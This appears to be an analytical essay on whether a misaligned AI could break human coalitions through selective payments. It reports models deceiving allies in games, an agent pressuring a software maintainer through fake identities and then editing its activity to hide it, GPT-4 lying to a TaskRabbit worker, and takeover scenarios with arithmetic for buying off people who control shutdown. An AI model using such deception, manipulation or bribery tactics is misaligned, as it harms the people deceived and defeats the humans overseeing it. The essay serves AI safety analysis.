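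In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues started a game with all six other powers treating Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in a single round of negotiation, using one of six methods, and ran 20 trials of each. Lies moved a power away from "enemy" about 11 per cent of the time and a fake administrator's command did so 31 per cent of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. The test covered attempts to break up a coalition by persuasion, without payment. Mistral Small, a fairly weak model, played all six opponents, and success was measured by whether they rated Turkey better, not by how they then moved.

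A dominant player can also try to stop a coalition from forming. Players in these games usually came to distrust anyone whose army grew, but OpenAI's o3 built a large army and stayed on good terms with the others. However, its opponents were all copies of one small model.

### The "alliance bank"

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950 as a four-player game that nobody can win without betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an online project from early 2026, reports 146 games among four models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 70 per cent of the longest games. It repeatedly persuaded allies to leave their chips with it in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then declared the bank closed. In one example, it planned in its private notes to ally with Blue and eliminate Yellow, while publicly telling Yellow that the two of them could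 win together.

Making incompatible promises to different players is close to a divide-and-rule offer, but in the bank the victims handed over their chips instead of receiving a payment. Neither this project nor the Diplomacy study reports how often a model split an alliance by making one member a separate promise.

In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared and the players took turns instead. The project attributes this to Gemini exploiting weak opponents and cooperating with those it expects to reciprocate. Identical models might also settle on the same convention because they reason alike.

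The project then let members of the public each play against three models. People won 88.4 per cent of 605 completed games. When a model captured a pile of chips, its victim was another model 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent if it had chosen at random between the two other models and the person. The models might have done better to unite against the person, but they weakened each other without the person having to offer them anything.

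*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* overstates its results when it concludes that AI deception doesn't yet work on people. The phrase "alliance bank" came up only seven times in the games with people, so the human players hardly faced that trick. They may have won because they were better at the game. They were volunteers who finished only about a tenth of the sessions they started, and several of the models were small.

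### Private favours for votes

The games above reward betrayal or tell the model what to aim for. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on whether models make selective offers of their own accord. Models play in groups of five, and each member decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into a shared pool. An elected manager sees what each member gave and can spend tokens to reward or punish individuals. Before each election, the candidates can send private messages to particular voters.

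When the job of manager was unpaid, only two of six models privately offered deals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 20 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), and Qwen Plus offered 12. When the manager earned a salary of 5 tokens a round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 also began trading favours for votes, but GPT-4o still did not.

The rules invited private deals, so the offers weren't entirely spontaneous. But the candidates were free not to make any, and a modest salary changed what three of the models did. The harm to everyone else is less clear than in the antitrust model. A manager who promises a reward to one voter has less to give the others, but the others don't suffer a loss comparable to x* when the wrong candidate wins.

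It is also unclear whether the favours won any votes. Groups in which every member was the same model kept their manager in all 27 elections, but they may have done so regardless of the incumbents' offers. The rates might also change if the experiment were repeated. Without communication or a manager, Gemini contributed to the pool 96 per cent of the time in one of the study's experiments and 55.5 per cent in another.

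Private messages also raised cooperation less than public ones. In groups without a manager, members contributed 59 per cent of the time when they couldn't communicate, 70 per cent when all messages were private, and 92 per cent when they could send public messages. Gemini contributed less often when all messages were private than when it couldn't communicate. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of private messages to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. Group size may matter too. In Cason and Mui's experiments, a private message between the two citizens reached the whole coalition, but in a group of five, a private message between two members leaves out the other three.

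Models' votes may be a poor guide to how people would vote. *Agent Island* (2026), another competition between models, found that models tended to vote for finalists from their own provider. Most of the models in these games also date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

### Pressure on an open-source maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. An agent is a model that can act by itself, such as by running programs or using websites. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which the agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. One of them instead tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several fake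 identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

This was pressure, and AISI mentions no offer of money. It is still relevant to coalitions because one agent can use several fake identities to look like a group that already agrees, and so convince a member that the others have given up. The tactic is less useful against someone with a veto, like this maintainer, who could refuse no matter how many strangers approved.

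Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to think it couldn't finish the task within the rules. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agent believed it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore shows that a model can start manipulating people without instructions, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use.

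One agent also spontaneously left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

An older and better-known case of a model using paid human help comes from a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in 2023. With researchers helping it use the odd-job site TaskRabbit, the model got a worker there to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker was selling a small service at an ordinary price and had no reason to think it would hurt anyone. Someone who knows she is betraying her allies might want much more money, or refuse.

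### Persuading people to give money

The strongest evidence on how people respond to AI is about persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the last one, 2,888 people each had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while talking to one of 18 professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

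Speed and volume seem to explain much of the models' advantage. In the earlier experiments, which were about political opinions, models beat elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to writing at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Persuasiveness also correlated more strongly with the number of factual claims than with the number of accurate ones. A model arguing for defection could therefore overwhelm people with doubtful reasons to think that they would lose little by defecting.

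But persuading someone to donate is very different from buying her defection. The donor gives up part of a small windfall for a cause that most people admire, and her gift helps whether or not others give. A coalition member who takes a side payment hurts her allies, has to guess what the other members will do, and has to trust the model to pay her later. The experiment provides little evidence about how she would deal with these problems.

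The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate. The models' effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months. Such fading would matter more to a ruler who needs his beneficiary's support every year than to a seller with binding contracts.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

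No published study appears to have had a model choose whom to pay in order to break a coalition of people. The closest design is in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of games for testing models. In one game, a committee of seven models votes on a policy, and each model can offer the others conditional payments from a budget of 5.

A study with people could use the ten-member coalition from earlier instead of the committee. The model would play the dominant party, and volunteers would play the members for real money. The experimenter would test the model's ability by checking whether it found the six cheapest members and paid them about 84 in total. She could then raise the threshold to nine, where outbidding the members all at once costs more than it gains, and check whether the model stopped trying.

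An experimenter who wants to learn whether a model would choose to exploit people has to give it a decent alternative. The fair buy-out from the first section would serve, since a party that gains 16 per member keeps 20 after compensating all ten. Paying only six would leave it 76. The instructions would mention neither plan. A model that kept choosing to pay only six would be showing that it is willing to hurt the other four, and not just that it can work out which plan earns more.

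Acceptance rates for an AI's offers should be compared with those for human payers who make the same offers. Landeo and Spier found that buyers signed more often when a human seller, rather than a computer, had chosen the terms, so people might be harder for an AI to buy off. However, their computer couldn't talk. An experimenter could measure how much conversation lowers the price by letting the model talk to some members and only send figures to others. If a member would refuse 12 from a silent payer but accept it after ten minutes of chat, the conversation has lowered that member's price by at least 2.

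She would also need to record both whether the coalition failed and why. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that total gains can hide important differences in how bargainers behave. Here, the coalition might fail because the model paid six members well or because it frightened all ten into accepting almost nothing. In some sessions, the model should also be free to keep the money after the members defect. If the experimenter guaranteed payment, the study could not show whether people trust an AI to pay or whether it would.

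## Whom a misaligned AI would pay, and whether its offers would hold

Until someone runs such an experiment, the idea that a misaligned AI would buy people off rests on argument and historical analogy. Several writers on AI risk have put it forward, usually as one step in a longer scenario. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligent AI that could quickly create vast wealth for itself or any human allies. Karnofsky argues that AIs of roughly human ability could recruit allies too, by deceiving or threatening people, rewarding them with valuable inventions and ways to make money, or making "genuine promises" to treat their helpers better once the AIs were in charge.

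In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described something closer to a divide-and-rule offer. He suggested that escaped AIs could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind in AI or were on bad terms with the leading powers, in return for infrastructure that the AIs would control. A government that hesitated would have to consider that another might accept, so refusing might not keep the AIs from getting infrastructure.

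In his essay on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo suggests picturing humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, with the advisers somehow ending up as the real rulers. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

Mohseni makes the closest formal argument. If an AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, because the AI can always turn to another. The groups are competing as suppliers, and the deals needn't harm those left out, but this competition gives an AI a similar reason to deal with people separately.

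No published work seems to have applied the exclusive-dealing model or Weingast's model to a misaligned AI. Applying them is an inference that is only as good as the match between the models' terms and the new situation.

### From customers to people who could stop an AI

| Term | Incumbent seller | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| N | Its customers | The people, companies or governments that could stop it together |
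| N* | Signatures that keep the rival out | Defections after which the rest can't stop it |
| x* | What a customer loses by paying the monopoly price | What a member loses if the AI prevails |
| π | Extra profit per customer | What the AI gains per member |

N* depends heavily on how the safeguards work. Suppose five officials control the switch that turns an AI off. If any one of them can use it alone, the AI has to win over all five. If all five must agree, it needs to win over only one. The first arrangement is much harder to defeat with payoffs, but it also lets one mistaken or malicious official shut down a useful system.

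Unlike a buyer who signs an exclusive contract, someone who takes an AI's money and stands aside loses x* only if her defection decides the outcome. If she is selfish, her price is therefore x* multiplied by the chance that it does. If x* is 1,400 and she puts that chance at one in a thousand, she should accept anything above 1.4.

The AI's budget is harder to fit into the model. Its gain from winning may be enormous, perhaps larger than what people would lose, in which case the model implies it could compensate everyone in full. But until it wins, it can only pay from what it already controls or, like Weingast's ruler, promise a share of the spoils.

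### Who would be cheap and who would be dear

The theory predicts that an AI would approach those who expect to lose little if it prevails. These might be governments with few allies, or people who think an AI could hardly rule them worse than their present rulers do. Tlaxcala fits this prediction, since it was already at odds with the empire it helped to defeat. A member's price depends on how much she expects to lose, which may be far less than she will actually lose. An AI could therefore also lower the price by persuading her that she would lose little. The evidence here comes only from cases, because the experiments gave every buyer the same loss.

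People who think their choice won't matter should also accept small payments, and the laboratory evidence for this is better. In an experiment in Copenhagen, sellers who already had one buyer's signature offered the other buyer almost nothing. In theory, a refusal by the first buyer should have mattered as little as one by the second, yet first buyers held out for much more. People accepted little when they could see that the coalition had already failed, but not when they had to deduce that it would. An AI facing people like these would have to pay its first recruits well.

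One member's defection can matter as much as many others'. In Chen and Zápal's model, a large buyer also has more to lose, so buying her saves the briber no money. An official could be cheaper relative to her influence, because she may control a decision that protects millions of people while bearing only one person's share of the loss. Mobutu repeatedly bought Nguza's support with offices, and Dal Bó noted that interest groups spend little on politicians compared with the favours they seem to get. Neither example is conclusive. The Sacred Union survived Nguza's departure, and no experiment has tested members who hold power on behalf of others.

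Veto holders should be expensive to buy off, since the AI can't go around them, but this prediction rests mostly on theory. Google's large payments to Apple are consistent with it, though Google would have paid a good deal for the default position anyway. The open-source maintainer who refused the agent's code in AISI's test did have a veto, but faced pressure and no offer of money. In the three-person experiments, one defection was always enough, so nobody had a veto.

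### When defeat means losing everything

The most serious objection is that people would refuse such offers at any price. A customer who signs a bad contract pays a little more for supplies, but someone who accepts a misaligned AI's offer might lose her life or freedom if the AI prevails, and no payment would make up for that.

This argument holds for anyone who knows that her decision is pivotal. An AI could win her over only by deceiving her, threatening her, or promising to spare her. The argument is less reassuring about large coalitions, because the AI may never need to pay a pivotal member, as Segal and Whinston's rule for offers made one after another shows. Nobody appears to have published the calculation for catastrophic losses, and the figures here are invented.

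Suppose each member loses 1,400 instead of 14, while the AI still gains 10 per member. If there are 100 members and 94 must defect, the AI gains only 1,000 in total. That is less than the price of one pivotal member, so the AI can't credibly threaten to buy someone else, and the coalition holds.

Now suppose there are 10,000 members and 9,400 must defect, the same proportion. The AI's whole gain is 100,000, enough to pay 71 members in full. If it has one refusal to spare, it will carry on after that refusal as long as it already holds 9,396 signatures. The four more it needs would cost 5,600, and it would still gain 6,040 from the 604 members who hadn't signed. Everyone can see this, so anyone it approaches after that point signs for nothing.

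Each additional refusal that the AI can spare moves this point earlier, by four signatures at first and by about 70 towards the end. The point reaches zero after 409 such steps, and the AI can spare 600 refusals. The first member it approaches therefore signs without being paid, although she would lose 140 times what the AI gains from her.

The rule treats each signature as worth 10 to the AI even if the coalition survives. That is reasonable for a seller, but an AI might gain nothing until the coalition fails. In that case, the AI would have the full 100,000 at stake until the end, so it would be even less willing to give up, and 133 steps would be enough.

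The number of steps in the original calculation is roughly

(x* / π) × ln(N / (N − N*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The steps don't increase if the coalition grows in proportion, but the number of refusals the AI can spare does. When 94 per cent must defect, the coalition fails for free once it has more than about 50 times as many members as the ratio of x* to π. With eight billion members, each could lose 160 million times what the AI gains from her. Only a loss that is infinite, or too large for the AI to cover even once, stops the sequence from starting.

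Hundreds of steps of backward reasoning don't reliably predict what real people would do. The Copenhagen experiment required only one step, and the first buyers still demanded more than half their loss. If each of the 409 steps had an independent 99 per cent chance of convincing people, the whole chain would convince them less than 2 per cent of the time. Members would also have to know how much the AI would gain, believe that it would keep buying after hundreds of refusals, and watch thousands of decisions in order. A coalition would probably notice what was happening and change its rules long before the end.

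But members could reach much the same conclusion without this reasoning. If each of the 10,000 thinks there is one chance in a thousand that her defection will decide the outcome, the AI can offer each of them 1.5, spending 15,000 to gain 100,000. An agreement to refuse doesn't solve the problem for selfish members, because a member who breaks it alone gets the money and the coalition still stands.

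The coalition could survive if exactly 9,399 members took the money and the other 601 knew that one more defection would break it. Each of the 601 would then refuse any offer below 1,400. This balance would be hard to reach, but a public count of defections would make it easier, since the remaining members would see that each of them mattered more as defections rose.

Money is also of little use to someone who expects to die if the coalition fails. The AI would have to offer her benefits she could enjoy before then, or safety afterwards. Shulman imagines AIs sparing people who surrender, which would make x* much smaller for them than for everyone else. Only those who believed the promise would resemble Weingast's beneficiary, who loses nothing by standing aside.

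### Promises from a party that is about to win

Nothing forces a victorious AI to pay its helpers. In Myerson's model, a ruler can recruit supporters because they could jointly overthrow him if he cheated any of them. Helpers would have no such power over an AI that had removed every human check on itself.

One reply is that the AI might honor its offers anyway because doing so would take few of its resources. Shulman points out that a victorious AI would have to give up little to keep humanity alive or to give a better deal to those who had cooperated. He adds that its promises might be true, although people would find this hard to check. Having to give up so little doesn't give the AI a reason to honor its offers, but it makes the AI more likely to do so if it already has one, such as a commitment to honesty or a need to impress other parties it still has to deal with.

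The conquistadors are a discouraging precedent because, as Kokotajlo notes, they later dominated their native allies in violation of the treaties they had signed. Tlaxcala, one of those allies, did keep its own government and some privileges. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors were good at judging when they could get away with breaking their word. Anyone with that skill would keep their promises while they still needed allies, so a good record before victory is weak evidence that they will keep their word afterward.

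Doubt about whether the AI will pay also raises the amount it must promise. A member who would accept a guaranteed 14 needs a promise of 140 if she thinks the AI has only a one in ten chance of paying, and more if each extra unit is worth less to her than the last. Very large promises may also be less believable.

If people doubted that an AI would pay them later, it could pay in advance, but then it would have to trust them to do their part. Someone could take the money and go on resisting, or report the offer, and no court would enforce the deal. The AI could waste limited funds this way, and its payments would leave records that investigators could follow.

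In Shulman's version, the AIs hand over some goods that bring an immediate benefit the recipient can verify, and promise the rest. Gradual exchange works well while each side still needs the other, but less well for the last and most important step, after which the AI no longer needs help. The credibility objection is therefore strong against a promised fortune after victory, but weaker against modest, prompt payments for acts that don't look decisive.

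### Open offers, secret offers and refusals

If the offers are public, members can see that others are defecting, so the AI can buy later members cheaply. But everybody also learns that an AI is trying to buy people. Governments could ban the payments or reward people for reporting them, and members could sign pacts like those between Optimum's lenders.

Secret offers avoid the warning but may be less effective, as in the exclusive-dealing model. If a defector is certain to lose x*, members could defeat token offers by agreeing to refuse them, but they would first have to know about the offers.

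An AI might also hide the fact that there is a coalition to betray. Patel doubted that any government would knowingly help an AI build up its power, but he suggested that the AI could pretend to be a human group. Someone deceived in this way, like the TaskRabbit worker who helped GPT-4, doesn't know she is losing anything, so she wouldn't want compensation for it. Both models assume that members know what they are giving up, so they don't cover her case, even though she may be the cheapest person to pay. Concealment is harder when the AI needs someone to abandon a safeguard whose purpose she understands.

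Some people refuse such offers on principle. They offer little protection to a large coalition that fails if half its members defect. But the coalition of 10,000 that fails only after 9,400 defections can't be broken this way if 601 members, slightly more than 6 per cent, refuse to be bought. The high-stakes calculation then no longer holds.

A larger share of second buyers refused profitable offers in Copenhagen, but that doesn't settle whether people would refuse a misaligned AI's offers. The sums were tiny, and a life-changing one might tempt many people. But the buyers were protecting only one stranger's modest earnings, and people might feel more strongly about betraying humanity to a machine.

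### Paying AIs to break ranks

Humans could also use selective offers against AIs. If several misaligned AIs were hiding their goals or helping one another escape control, people might need to win over only one that could give convincing evidence against the rest, so N* might be 1. Competition authorities similarly offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess.

Redwood Research's 2025 post *Making deals with early schemers* argues for such offers. A schemer is a misaligned AI that strategically hides its aims. The post imagines one that is too weak to take over and that expects its developer to replace it soon. This AI behaves well most of the time but sabotages safety research without being caught. Its more capable successor is also misaligned and eventually takes over. Redwood Research thinks a deal with the first AI could have prevented this.

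The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could spend some of the money once people had partly confirmed that it was cooperating, but most would stay invested until people could judge its conduct properly. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and reveal any signals that AIs used to collude.

Redwood Research describes this as a coalitional game in which the early AI can side with humans or with a later AI. Humans have an advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly. The later AI might not share the early one's goals and would have no obligation to reward it. Like the unpaid buyers, the later AI would lose from a deal but can't make a counter-offer.

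Divide-and-rule offers depend on the AIs wanting different things. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers copies of one model that care as much about payments to other copies as to themselves. Paying one copy would then satisfy all of them, so a fair bargain would be cheap. But the copies would act as a single member of the coalition, and none would betray the others for a private reward, because it would count their losses as its own.

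An informer is also worth much more before misaligned AIs pass a tipping point in the population than after it, especially if people rely on AIs to monitor other AIs. Mohseni models a population in which aligned AIs give some of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and risk being caught. Suppose the aligned AIs give away 20 per cent. If monitors catch a misaligned AI half the time and remove 80 per cent of its resources, it loses 40 per cent on average, so misaligned AIs die out. But the monitors come from the same population. Once half of them are misaligned, detection falls by half and the average loss falls to 20 per cent. Beyond that point, misaligned AIs lose less than aligned ones give away, so they take over.

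### What an AI would charge, and whether it would believe the offer

The price depends on how the AI values resources. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average amount it can expect, and it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its suggested target is the utility function

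u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly further wealth stops mattering. Utility never exceeds 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more than a moderate fortune.

Suppose α is 0.01, and the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that humans have a 51 per cent chance of paying as promised. A payment of x is enough if

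0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. If it thought payment was 80 per cent likely, about $98 would do. An AI with an α of one in a million would want about $3.94 million, which is still far less than half the universe.

Small offers are also easier to believe than vast ones. But the scheme fails whenever the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. It also relies on training AIs to be risk-averse, which nobody has yet shown to work reliably, although Forethought is cautiously optimistic because risk aversion is a broad target. Redwood Research avoids part of the problem by focusing on AIs with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control. Even a risk-neutral AI in that position might accept slightly more than 1 per cent of everything if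 it were sure of being paid, or slightly more than 2 per cent if it thought the chance of being paid was 50 per cent.

Humans can back their promises with courts, endowments and independent trustees, which a misaligned AI lacks. But AIs can't yet own property or enforce contracts themselves, and developers control most of what AIs see. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers often put models in invented situations to see whether they will misbehave. A model that has learned this has good reason to treat a generous offer as another test. Some researchers want developers to mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. The tag would be credible only if developers never used it to deceive, even when that would make a test more informative.

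It is also unclear what AIs want and whether one conversation with a model can bind its other copies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, and in one version paired the objection with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But according to Transformer, the money had no more effect on its behaviour than the chance to take its objection to Fish. The experiment shows that a model may respond to a cooperative option, but provides little evidence that payment persuades it.

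Badly designed offers could make matters worse. If a developer paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme in order to sell the evidence. Confessing may also leave the AI worse off despite the payment, since the developer would probably modify it or keep it out of use. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that such obstacles combine roughly multiplicatively. For example, if a deal had to offer the AI enough, offer humans enough and be credible, and each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, about one proposed deal in eight would work.

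A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests tailoring the payment to the AI's values, with much more for AIs whose satisfaction rises in direct proportion to their resources. This follows the logic of selective offers, because such AIs are the hardest to satisfy with small sums. But it would also give every AI a reason to claim to be one of them, and people would have to work out which claims were true before they paid.
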